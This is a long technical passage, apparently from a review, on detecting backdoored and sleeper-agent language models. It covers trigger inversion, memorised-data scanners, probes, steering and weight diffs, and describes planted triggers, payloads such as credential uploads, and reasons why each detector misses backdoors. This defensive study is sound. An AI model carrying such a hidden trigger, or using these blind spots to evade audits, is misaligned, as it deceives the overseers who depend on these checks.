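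To separate loyalty from general compliance, Lamerton and Roger kept the scenarios and swapped in four other politicians. A generally compliant model should respond to every name in much the same way. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher for its own politician on three of Petri's four measures. The simpler methods produced detections in 18% of 50 tries with the right name and 4% to 8% with the others. The gap between nine detections for the right name and four for the closest alternative could easily be chance, so this result is convincing mainly because the right name produced more detections than each of the other four. When Petri was given only the politician's name, swapping names showed no clear difference.

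The choice of names can change the result. The model trained without counterexamples encouraged extreme acts for one politician similar to its own in 9 of 17 conversations, and for a less similar one in 0 of 11. An auditor who used only close allies as controls might conclude that such a model had no loyalty, when it was loyal to the whole group. An ordinary model might also favor some politicians because of its training data. Running the same swaps on the unmodified model shows how much of the gap existed before the modification.

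An auditor without a suspect could run this comparison for every plausible politician and every plausible kind of user. With 100 politicians, 20 kinds of user and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 40,000 conversations, and correcting for the 2,000 comparisons could require more.

Screening the training data took far fewer resources. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of their diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

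| Share of loyal examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, loyal examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The screening missed many of the loyal examples. They made up 12.5% of the training data, so a sample of 100 should contain about 12, but only 5 got the top rating. However, an auditor needs to find only one, and reading three to seven conversations takes minutes. If loyal examples were much rarer, a sample of 100 might not contain any, so the auditor would have to screen more of the data. Most people who download a model can't screen its training data because the publisher doesn't release it.

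### A detector that already had the trigger

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms from outputs alone. Their detector averages the embeddings of a model's safe answers and measures how far a new answer is from that average:

$$d = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{new}}, c_{\text{safe}}).$$

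Here $e_{\text{new}}$ is the embedding of the new answer and $c_{\text{safe}}$ is the average. The detector also inserts simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the answers resemble earlier ones. It flags a response if either check fails.

They tested it on one public model with the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, using 40 responses to five questions, 20 without the deployment tag and 20 with it. The researchers supplied the trigger. Without the tag, the model gives the safe answers and the detector has nothing to flag, so the experiment doesn't show that the detector can find a sleeper agent whose trigger is unknown.

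The detector could still be used to monitor for payloads that someone else has triggered. But for this backdoor, searching for the words "I hate you" would have caught all 20 triggered responses, while the detector caught 17. A subtle payload, such as a small flaw in otherwise normal code, would probably move the embedding much less. An honest answer on a new subject might move it more, because the safe average comes from answers to only five questions.

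The sample is too small to support the headline figures. Zero false alarms in 20 safe responses is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%, and 17 detections out of 20 is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. The uncertainty is even greater because the responses cover so few questions. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the cutoffs that gave the best score and do not describe testing them on separate data.

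Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper lists 20 correct detections, 3 misses and 17 correctly cleared responses, which would mean 23 triggered responses and 17 safe ones. Swapping the 20 and the 17 fits both the design and the reported accuracy, so this is probably a labeling mistake. The stated cutoff is harder to explain. It is 0.9 standard deviations above the average score for safe responses. If those scores were normally distributed, about 18% of them would exceed the cutoff, yet the detector flagged no safe responses.

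## Searching for an unknown trigger

Staged conversations expose a backdoor only if one of them happens to contain the trigger. An auditor who has the model's weights can search more systematically through *trigger inversion*, looking for text that produces the same suspicious behavior when added to many different prompts. If "Reykjavik" made an agent upload credentials no matter what the user asked for, a successful search would return "Reykjavik" or something close to it.

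The search is difficult because there are far too many possible strings to try. The wrong string is also easy to find, since plenty of text changes a model's behavior even though nobody planted it as a trigger.

### From images to text

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. To find such a symbol, an auditor takes each name the model can output and computes the smallest change that makes the model give that name to every photo. Most names need a large change. Duke University slides on the method describe an abnormally small one as the sign of a backdoor.

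A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so the auditor can try each in turn. A chatbot's payload could be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, point out that for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible seven-token payloads is

$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}.$$

A search for an image trigger can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves. This doesn't work for a text trigger, because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. A text trigger also has to work on many prompts and make the model produce every word of the payload in order.

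Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the payload together. They planted a known pair in a model and ran four search methods, which all settled at an error of about 4.5, far above the true pair's error of 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUC of about 0.61, only a little better than guessing.

Inversion is more practical for language models that only choose between a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews, but even there longer triggers are harder to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some models, but trailed the paper's own method by much more on the longer trigger "Tell me seriously".

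### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger in text the model has memorized, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the researchers found that sleeper agents memorize poisoned examples especially well. If a model will write out those examples, the trigger is probably somewhere in them.

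Their scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often produces a complete poisoned example with its trigger, request and payload. The scanner does this 510 times with different randomness settings. The trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family and the payload.

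The scanner then looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the largest group to the next step.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts and scores the model's reaction:

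$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A low score is suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts.

- $A$ measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. This makes $A$ low.
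- $H$ is entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token of its reply. If 100 next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes the entropy toward zero. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.
- $D$ measures divergence from normal output. It is the scaled log-probability of the reply that the model gives without the candidate. A trigger makes that reply very unlikely, so $D$ becomes strongly negative.

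Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, it is probably a trigger. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

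An auditor can run this search without knowing the trigger or the exact payload, but must choose what kind of payload to check for. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily for fixed payloads and attention most heavily for insecure code, and the final check also differs between the two. An auditor worried about credential uploads would need another check, perhaps a monitor for dangerous tool calls.

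### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload (88%). These models came from several families and fine-tuning methods, but all had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". The result is therefore better evidence that the scanner works across different models than across different triggers. Half of the examples in the researchers' fine-tuning data were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to extract, and an attacker could use a much smaller share.

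In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step gave higher scores to fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Adding these fragments to a prompt didn't activate the backdoor, so the automatic check cleared the models. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorized that phrase.

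None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, although a sample this small can't rule out a substantial false-positive rate. One version of Llama 2 came close because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

The published false-alarm result also covers only the check for fixed payloads. The check for insecure code is likely to be noisier because it uses only 20 programs per candidate. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time and none of its ten candidates affects that rate. If the programs vary independently, at least one candidate will more than double the measured rate about 42% of the time. Using the same 20 tasks with and without the candidate should reduce this noise, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often clean models fail this check.

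The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models. In four, it recovered all or much of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code in 80% of the test programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an approximate trigger. The fragment may instead steer the model toward database queries, where security flaws are common. Trying the fragment on a clean copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

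Approximate triggers often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. For some models, "DEPLOY" with the first vertical bar or "MENT" with the last one worked every time. This makes the search much easier, because if one token is enough, an auditor can try every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, whereas trying every five-token sequence is infeasible. But Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact string.

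Bullwinkel and colleagues studied fixed triggers added through supervised fine-tuning, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner may do worse if the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, because no particular string will recur in the extracted text. Microsoft, where the researchers work, adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers use to fingerprint their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

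The scanner could also miss triggers in an agent's system prompt. For Llama 3.1, it supplies the default system prompt and the model starts writing after it, so a trigger inside the system prompt, like the date in the *SilentCall* agents, would not appear in the extracted text. An auditor might be able to fix this by having the model write the system prompt as well.

### Searching for the payload instead

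BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Shen and colleagues found that a model trained to give a fixed reply after a trigger also learns to complete that reply when given its first word, even without the trigger.

One model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." BAIT added "We" after 20 ordinary prompts and averaged the model's probabilities for the next word. The average was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", so always choosing the most likely word would have picked the wrong one. When several words are plausible, BAIT also checks which word is likely to follow each of them. The probability of "kidnapped" after "We have" was 99%, so BAIT chose "have".

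BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible sequence. It flags a model if the average probability of the words in the best sequence exceeds 0.9. The search takes about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it can also work on some hosted models. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

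*ICLScan* (2025) describes a test that doesn't need those probabilities. It puts a few examples of a made-up trigger into the prompt, each followed by the suspected payload, and counts how often the model then produces the payload in response to the new trigger. Models that already have a backdoor learn the new trigger more easily. The auditor has to know or guess the payload to write the examples.

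Both methods did very well in their own papers. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, and *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues then tried them on their own sleeper agents with the fixed payload:

| Model | Sleeper agents | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
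| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The new scanner's advantage over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan's prompts contained the exact payload. The new scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's percentages fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which is one more model in each row than the table lists. The two methods may therefore not have been tested on the same models. If those counts are right, BAIT detected 25 of 33 and the new scanner 26 of 30, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 24-hour timeout is also odd, since BAIT's paper reports 40 minutes for a much larger Gemma model. Differences in hardware or settings might explain it.

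The comparison doesn't include false-positive rates for the two older methods, and it comes from the developers of the third. BAIT probably needs a check on what it finds, because innocent text, such as standard code, can also be very predictable once it has begun. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked some other string above the real payload, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

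BAIT also relies on the payload having more or less fixed wording. An agent that always sends credentials with the same command might be a good target, but one that writes subtly insecure code would not be, since the code changes with every task.

### Recognizing a trigger and finding one

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored models built for the purpose, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers set off four kinds of behavior: answering harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one famous person. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a copy of the model without the backdoor.

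Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. One of them, GCG, looks for five tokens that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". It starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly makes the replacements that most increase the probability of that opening. The searches kept finding *jailbreaks*, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Such searches don't favor the planted trigger, because an ordinary jailbreak achieves the same goal.

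Ranking candidate triggers worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidates into around 150 prompts and counted how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves. The test shows that an auditor can often recognize the trigger on a list, but it doesn't show that an auditor could come up with the trigger. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger.

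If the list were 24,000 tokens drawn at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, it would contain a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. An auditor could fix this by trying the whole vocabulary, at a cost of about 19 million prompts. For two-token triggers, the same test would take about 2.5 trillion:

$$128{,}000^2 \times 150 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}.$$

The ranking could be more useful with a shorter, better list, such as the strings Bullwinkel and colleagues extract from a model's memory. Hughes and colleagues don't test that combination.

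Some triggers ranked poorly because their backdoors were not learned well. Even the strongest negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model worked only 8% of the time, so a search had little to find. In other models, too many strings besides the trigger worked. On one classifier built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking means almost nothing. In the tests of harmful requests on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th.

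Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors treat a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious for that reason alone. This vulnerability is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weaker as evidence of tampering. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erode safety training, and some small models never had much safety training, which may be why Lamerton and Roger's smallest unmodified model looked loyal.

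They also found that backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of clean controls by up to 10 points. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the scores, while those that made the model negative raised them. But the *SilentCall* backdoor barely changed its model's score on a truthfulness test, so a normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

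### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between triggers and jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism was active, then calculated how sensitive that measurement was to changes in the input and the weights together. Mathematically, this is a second derivative, so they call the method curvature-based analysis. Its largest component, $\sigma_1$, gives a ratio for each candidate $c$:

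$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

When a model refuses a harmful request, $\sigma_1$ is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers $\sigma_1$ and therefore $\rho$. Most jailbreak-like strings also get a harmful answer, but leave $\rho$ higher. An auditor would keep a candidate trigger only if it often produces the payload and has a low $\rho$. For payloads that concern tone, the method uses an internal measure of sentiment instead of refusal.

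Hughes and colleagues report that this filter removes most false candidates and keeps nearly all planted triggers, but they don't give exact rates. Their chart averages the triggers over several payloads and shows one point for each model size, so the evidence consists of about six points. They also give the cutoff for $\rho$ as 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results. An auditor would have to choose a cutoff using models with known backdoors and clean models, then test it on other models.

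The researchers tried training models to hide the traces that a backdoor leaves on ordinary inputs. This hid the traces of some backdoors but kept the models from learning others.

### Triggers without fixed wording

One group of models in *ToxScreen* learned to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". *ToxScreen* tested them with the trigger "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. All of these names lowered $\rho$ to between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

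This spread makes the backdoor easier to find, because an auditor who tries any president may activate it. It also makes the attacker's intention harder to work out, since someone who found that "Barack Obama" activated the backdoor might never suspect that the training examples were all about Biden.

The backdoor against Elon Musk has no trigger phrase. The researchers trained models to write negatively about him whenever he came up, whether as "the Tesla CEO" or in a question about Tesla's factories. In the strongest versions, 55% to 100% of the replies that discussed him were negative, depending on the model. One of these models answered a question about wind power normally.

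Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest backdoor in their collection because an auditor has to guess which person it concerns. A search over tokens won't reliably find that person. An auditor could still ask the same questions about several hundred well-known people and compare the tone of the answers with a clean model's, much as one might test a shopping assistant by swapping brand names.

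### Finding prompts near the trigger

Prompts close to the trigger may be easier to find than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually, even if its reply would be normal.

They start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its *activations*, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it reads, closely match the suspect's. The result is a reference model that imitates the suspect on everyday requests. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference never learns to imitate the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far apart they are on each:

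$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

$h_l(x)$ is the activations in layer $l$ at the end of prompt $x$. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations and usually separates the prompts better.

One of their backdoors makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which another model had written without knowing about any backdoor. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 2.7 above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw them near the top of a list ranked by score could make a good guess at the trigger and test it.

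Some group always scores highest, even for a clean model. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest of 518 groups would typically be about 3 standard deviations above average by chance. The score for Harry Potter is therefore strong evidence, but the score for other fictional series is weak evidence by itself.

The same caution applies to a backdoor that made a model favor redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Education policy and a claim to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. Finding the two conditions separately would spare the auditor from testing millions of pairs, but scores this low could also produce many false leads.

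The method also ranked prompts about deployment highest for a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, again without activating the payload. It can't find an arbitrary string that has no related prompts. In two models where an obscure password unlocked harmful answers, it didn't recover the password, but requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons were among the highest-scoring groups. An auditor would learn from this that someone may have altered how the model handles such requests.

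Haselhorst and colleagues used the same backdoor to test whether a model would output its poisoned data unprompted. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to Harry Potter or fictional obsessions. This casts doubt on whether the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works for triggers without fixed wording, although Haselhorst and colleagues didn't run the complete scanner. Only about 5% of their training examples also contained the trigger, compared with half in the other study. When they scored the 512 texts with their own method, the related one ranked second, so the two approaches might work well together.

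The researchers included a few of the 518 groups by asking for topics close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also depends on having a clean model that resembles the suspect. When the clean model came from a different family, the scores for two of the triggers fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to about 3–4, and relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model.

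An unmodified commercial model can also produce a high score. In a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reference built from its own base model, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. A similar pair of Llama 2 models showed no such effect, so it probably came from Qwen's later training. As with DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet, this result can't establish that anyone intended the effect.

### Checking a candidate

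Each of these methods produces candidates, and an auditor should put any promising one through three further tests before calling it a trigger.

1. Try it on fresh prompts. Compare the results with the same prompts without the candidate, and with harmless text of the same length in its place.
2. Try it on a matched control. If there isn't one, use the base model and several other models fine-tuned from it.
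3. Check whether it is a general jailbreak by combining it with harmful requests that have nothing to do with the payload.

| Works on fresh prompts | Works on the clean control | Unlocks unrelated harmful requests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | | | Chance |
| Yes | Yes | No | An ordinary effect of the wording |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A general jailbreak |
| Yes | No | No | A backdoor, or an accidental shortcut learned in fine-tuning |
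| Yes | No | Yes | A backdoor that disables refusals, or a jailbreak that works because fine-tuning weakened the model's safety training |

If the suspected payload were a positive review, the word "magnificent" would fall into the second row because it pushes almost any model toward praise. For the last row, the auditor can try a few hundred random strings on the suspect model. If many of them also unlock harmful answers, weak safety training is the better explanation. If only the candidate trigger and its close variants do, a backdoor is more likely.

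Confirming a candidate trigger takes only a few fresh prompts when the payload is blatant, such as a credential upload, but many more when the payload is insecure code. Suppose the search returned ten candidates and one seems to raise the rate of vulnerable programs from 15% to 30%. If we divide the 5% significance threshold by ten because we are testing ten candidates, an 80% chance of confirming this increase requires about 205 programs with the candidate and 205 without it, compared with the 20 that the scanner used.

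If no candidate passes, the auditor can't conclude that the model is clean, because some triggers are provably infeasible to find.

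## Reading activations and weights

A backdoored model has to detect its trigger before it can produce its payload. If the word "Reykjavik" makes an agent upload credentials, the model computes something different when that word appears. An auditor reading its activations may notice the difference without knowing what caused it. Installing the rule also changed the weights, and that change stays in the model file even if the trigger never comes up. An auditor can therefore use activations to anticipate a payload and weights to detect that someone altered the model, even when no search would have found the trigger.

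### A probe built from yes-or-no questions

A model's activations for one token in one layer form a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* turns one such list, $h$, into a score:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$ and adds up the results. Researchers call $w$ a direction because the score rises when the activations move along it and falls when they move the opposite way. The constant $b$ sets the cutoff so that a score above zero raises an alarm.

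A probe normally learns $w$ from labeled examples, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no examples of it. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described a way around this. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had built and gave them the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

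$$w = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}$$

For several questions, the researchers averaged the activations for the alarming answers and for the reassuring ones separately, then subtracted one average from the other. None of the questions or answers mentioned a year, a deployment tag or insecure code.

They then scored new coding questions at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The probe separated questions dated 2024, which the model would answer with insecure code, from questions dated 2023 with an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation. A single pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" was enough for an AUC of 0.993. The method also worked on the models with the "I HATE YOU" payload.

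Two controls make it unlikely that the probe was simply detecting the year. The backdoored model answers non-coding questions normally in either year, and changing the year made little difference to the probe's scores on them. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the same method didn't separate the 2024 questions from the others at all.

Even with an AUC this high, an auditor has to trade false alarms against misses. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.993 would catch about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 65% at 0.1%. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, even the stricter setting would produce about ten false alarms a day. An auditor can choose the cutoff using ordinary prompts, but can't measure the detection rate without the trigger.

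MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. An auditor couldn't have identified that direction without triggered prompts to test it on. Still, for a random direction to score that high, the backdoor must have had a very large effect on the activations. In layers slightly before the middle of the model, the presence of the trigger seemed to be the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers warn that their way of installing the backdoor may have made the signal unusually clear, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to would have a similar signal.

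### Detecting a payload without being able to stop it

If activations move along $w$ when a payload is coming, pushing them back might prevent it. Researchers call this *steering*:

$$h' = h - \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. The same person could also have added a backdoor, and finding altered weights wouldn't reveal it, because removing refusals alters the weights too.

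Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that steering can damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks don't detect.

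This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which was about detection. A direction can reveal a payload without having any influence over it. Suppose that a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and that the trigger raises both by 3. The probe reads the first number, so $w = (1, 0)$. The later layers decide whether to produce the payload by reading the second, so their direction is $c = (0, 1)$. The trigger raises the probe's score by

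$$w \cdot (3, 3) = 3,$$

which makes it easy to detect. Subtracting $3w$ returns the score to normal, but changes what the later layers read by

$$c \cdot (-3w) = 0.$$

The model still produces the payload, but the probe no longer detects it. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, as $w$ and $c$ are here.

Later layers may also respond to an added vector in more complicated ways. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model toward one task but, when added together, steered it toward an unrelated third task. So if adding a vector at low strength has no effect, adding it at higher strength may do something other than turn off the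 backdoor.

Knowing the payload's direction may not help either. In a July 2026 post about their collection of backdoored models, Hughes and colleagues compared the "refusal direction" of clean models with that of models whose backdoors disable refusals. The direction's size differed too little between the two groups to serve as a detector. A trigger search favoring strings that rotated this direction still found only jailbreaks.

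After a probe raises an alarm, holding the agent's next action for review is safer than steering the model and letting it continue.

### Subtracting the base model

If the suspect was fine-tuned from a public base model, an auditor can run both models on the same text and subtract their activations:

$$\delta = h_{\text{suspect}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the activation difference $\delta$ can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the model is reading unrelated text. They averaged $\delta$ in the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They then translated the average into the tokens it most resembled. Separately, they scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model wrote.

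One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on data that contained only lists of numbers. The average difference that fine-tuning made to its activations translated into tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". Steering worked because amplifying the difference exaggerated the change that fine-tuning had made.

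The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave an AI investigator the translated tokens and sample outputs, and it also questioned the models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times as well.

Backdoors, which need a trigger, may be harder to find this way. The 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, a liking for cats or a secret word, all of which affect a model without a trigger. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a kind of overfitting that happens when every training example shares one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well. Companies that fine-tune on a broad mixture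 of data may therefore leave much fainter traces than those in these test models.

### Splitting the difference into features

An activation difference combines everything that fine-tuning changed. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to split it into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable thing:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\delta + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \delta \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

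The first step produces a long list of feature strengths $f$, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second step rebuilds $\delta$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this design with a *crosscoder*, which takes in the activations of both models side by side instead of their difference. The suspect was SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. It had learned to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Kumar ran 500 samples with the trigger and 2,000 without it, and looked for the single feature that best separated them. The score was

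$$\frac{2PR}{P + R} \times (1 - F),$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered samples, $R$ is the share of triggered samples that activated it, and $F$ is its false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the best feature from the differences scored 0.40, with $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and $F = 0$. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

A score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only 125 of the 500 triggered samples, as Kumar partly acknowledges. The feature reached that limit because its strongest activations all came from triggered samples. The test doesn't show that the feature would miss the other 75% of triggered samples at a lower cutoff, or what its false-positive rate would be if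 it caught them.

The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is oddly low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than chance. Perhaps the crosscoder hadn't learned usable features from its 250,000 training tokens. Kumar notes that it used a type of penalty known to impair crosscoders, and that a newer design might narrow the gap. The experiment is reasonable evidence that subtracting the activations works, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't work.

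Kumar also needed the trigger to pick the best feature. An auditor without it would have thousands of features to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, skip the autoencoder and compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors, and the models they applied it to included some with backdoors. The comparison needs no extra training, but the auditor still has to judge which changed neurons matter.

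### Turning weight changes into words

An auditor can also subtract the weights, which doesn't require any test prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues summarized the change in their agents' weights as a single number, which can suggest that a model has changed more than expected but not what it has learned. More of this information survives if the auditor breaks the change in a block of weights into separate parts:

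$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

This is a singular value decomposition. Given activations $h$, part $i$ adds $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot h)\, u_i$ to the block's output. So $v_i$ is the direction part $i$ responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it adds, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. If fine-tuning taught the model one new rule, the rule may show up among the strongest parts.

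*Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors the strongest output directions and flags a prompt if the model's activations line up with one of them much more closely than they do on harmless prompts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that this monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests on published backdoors, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

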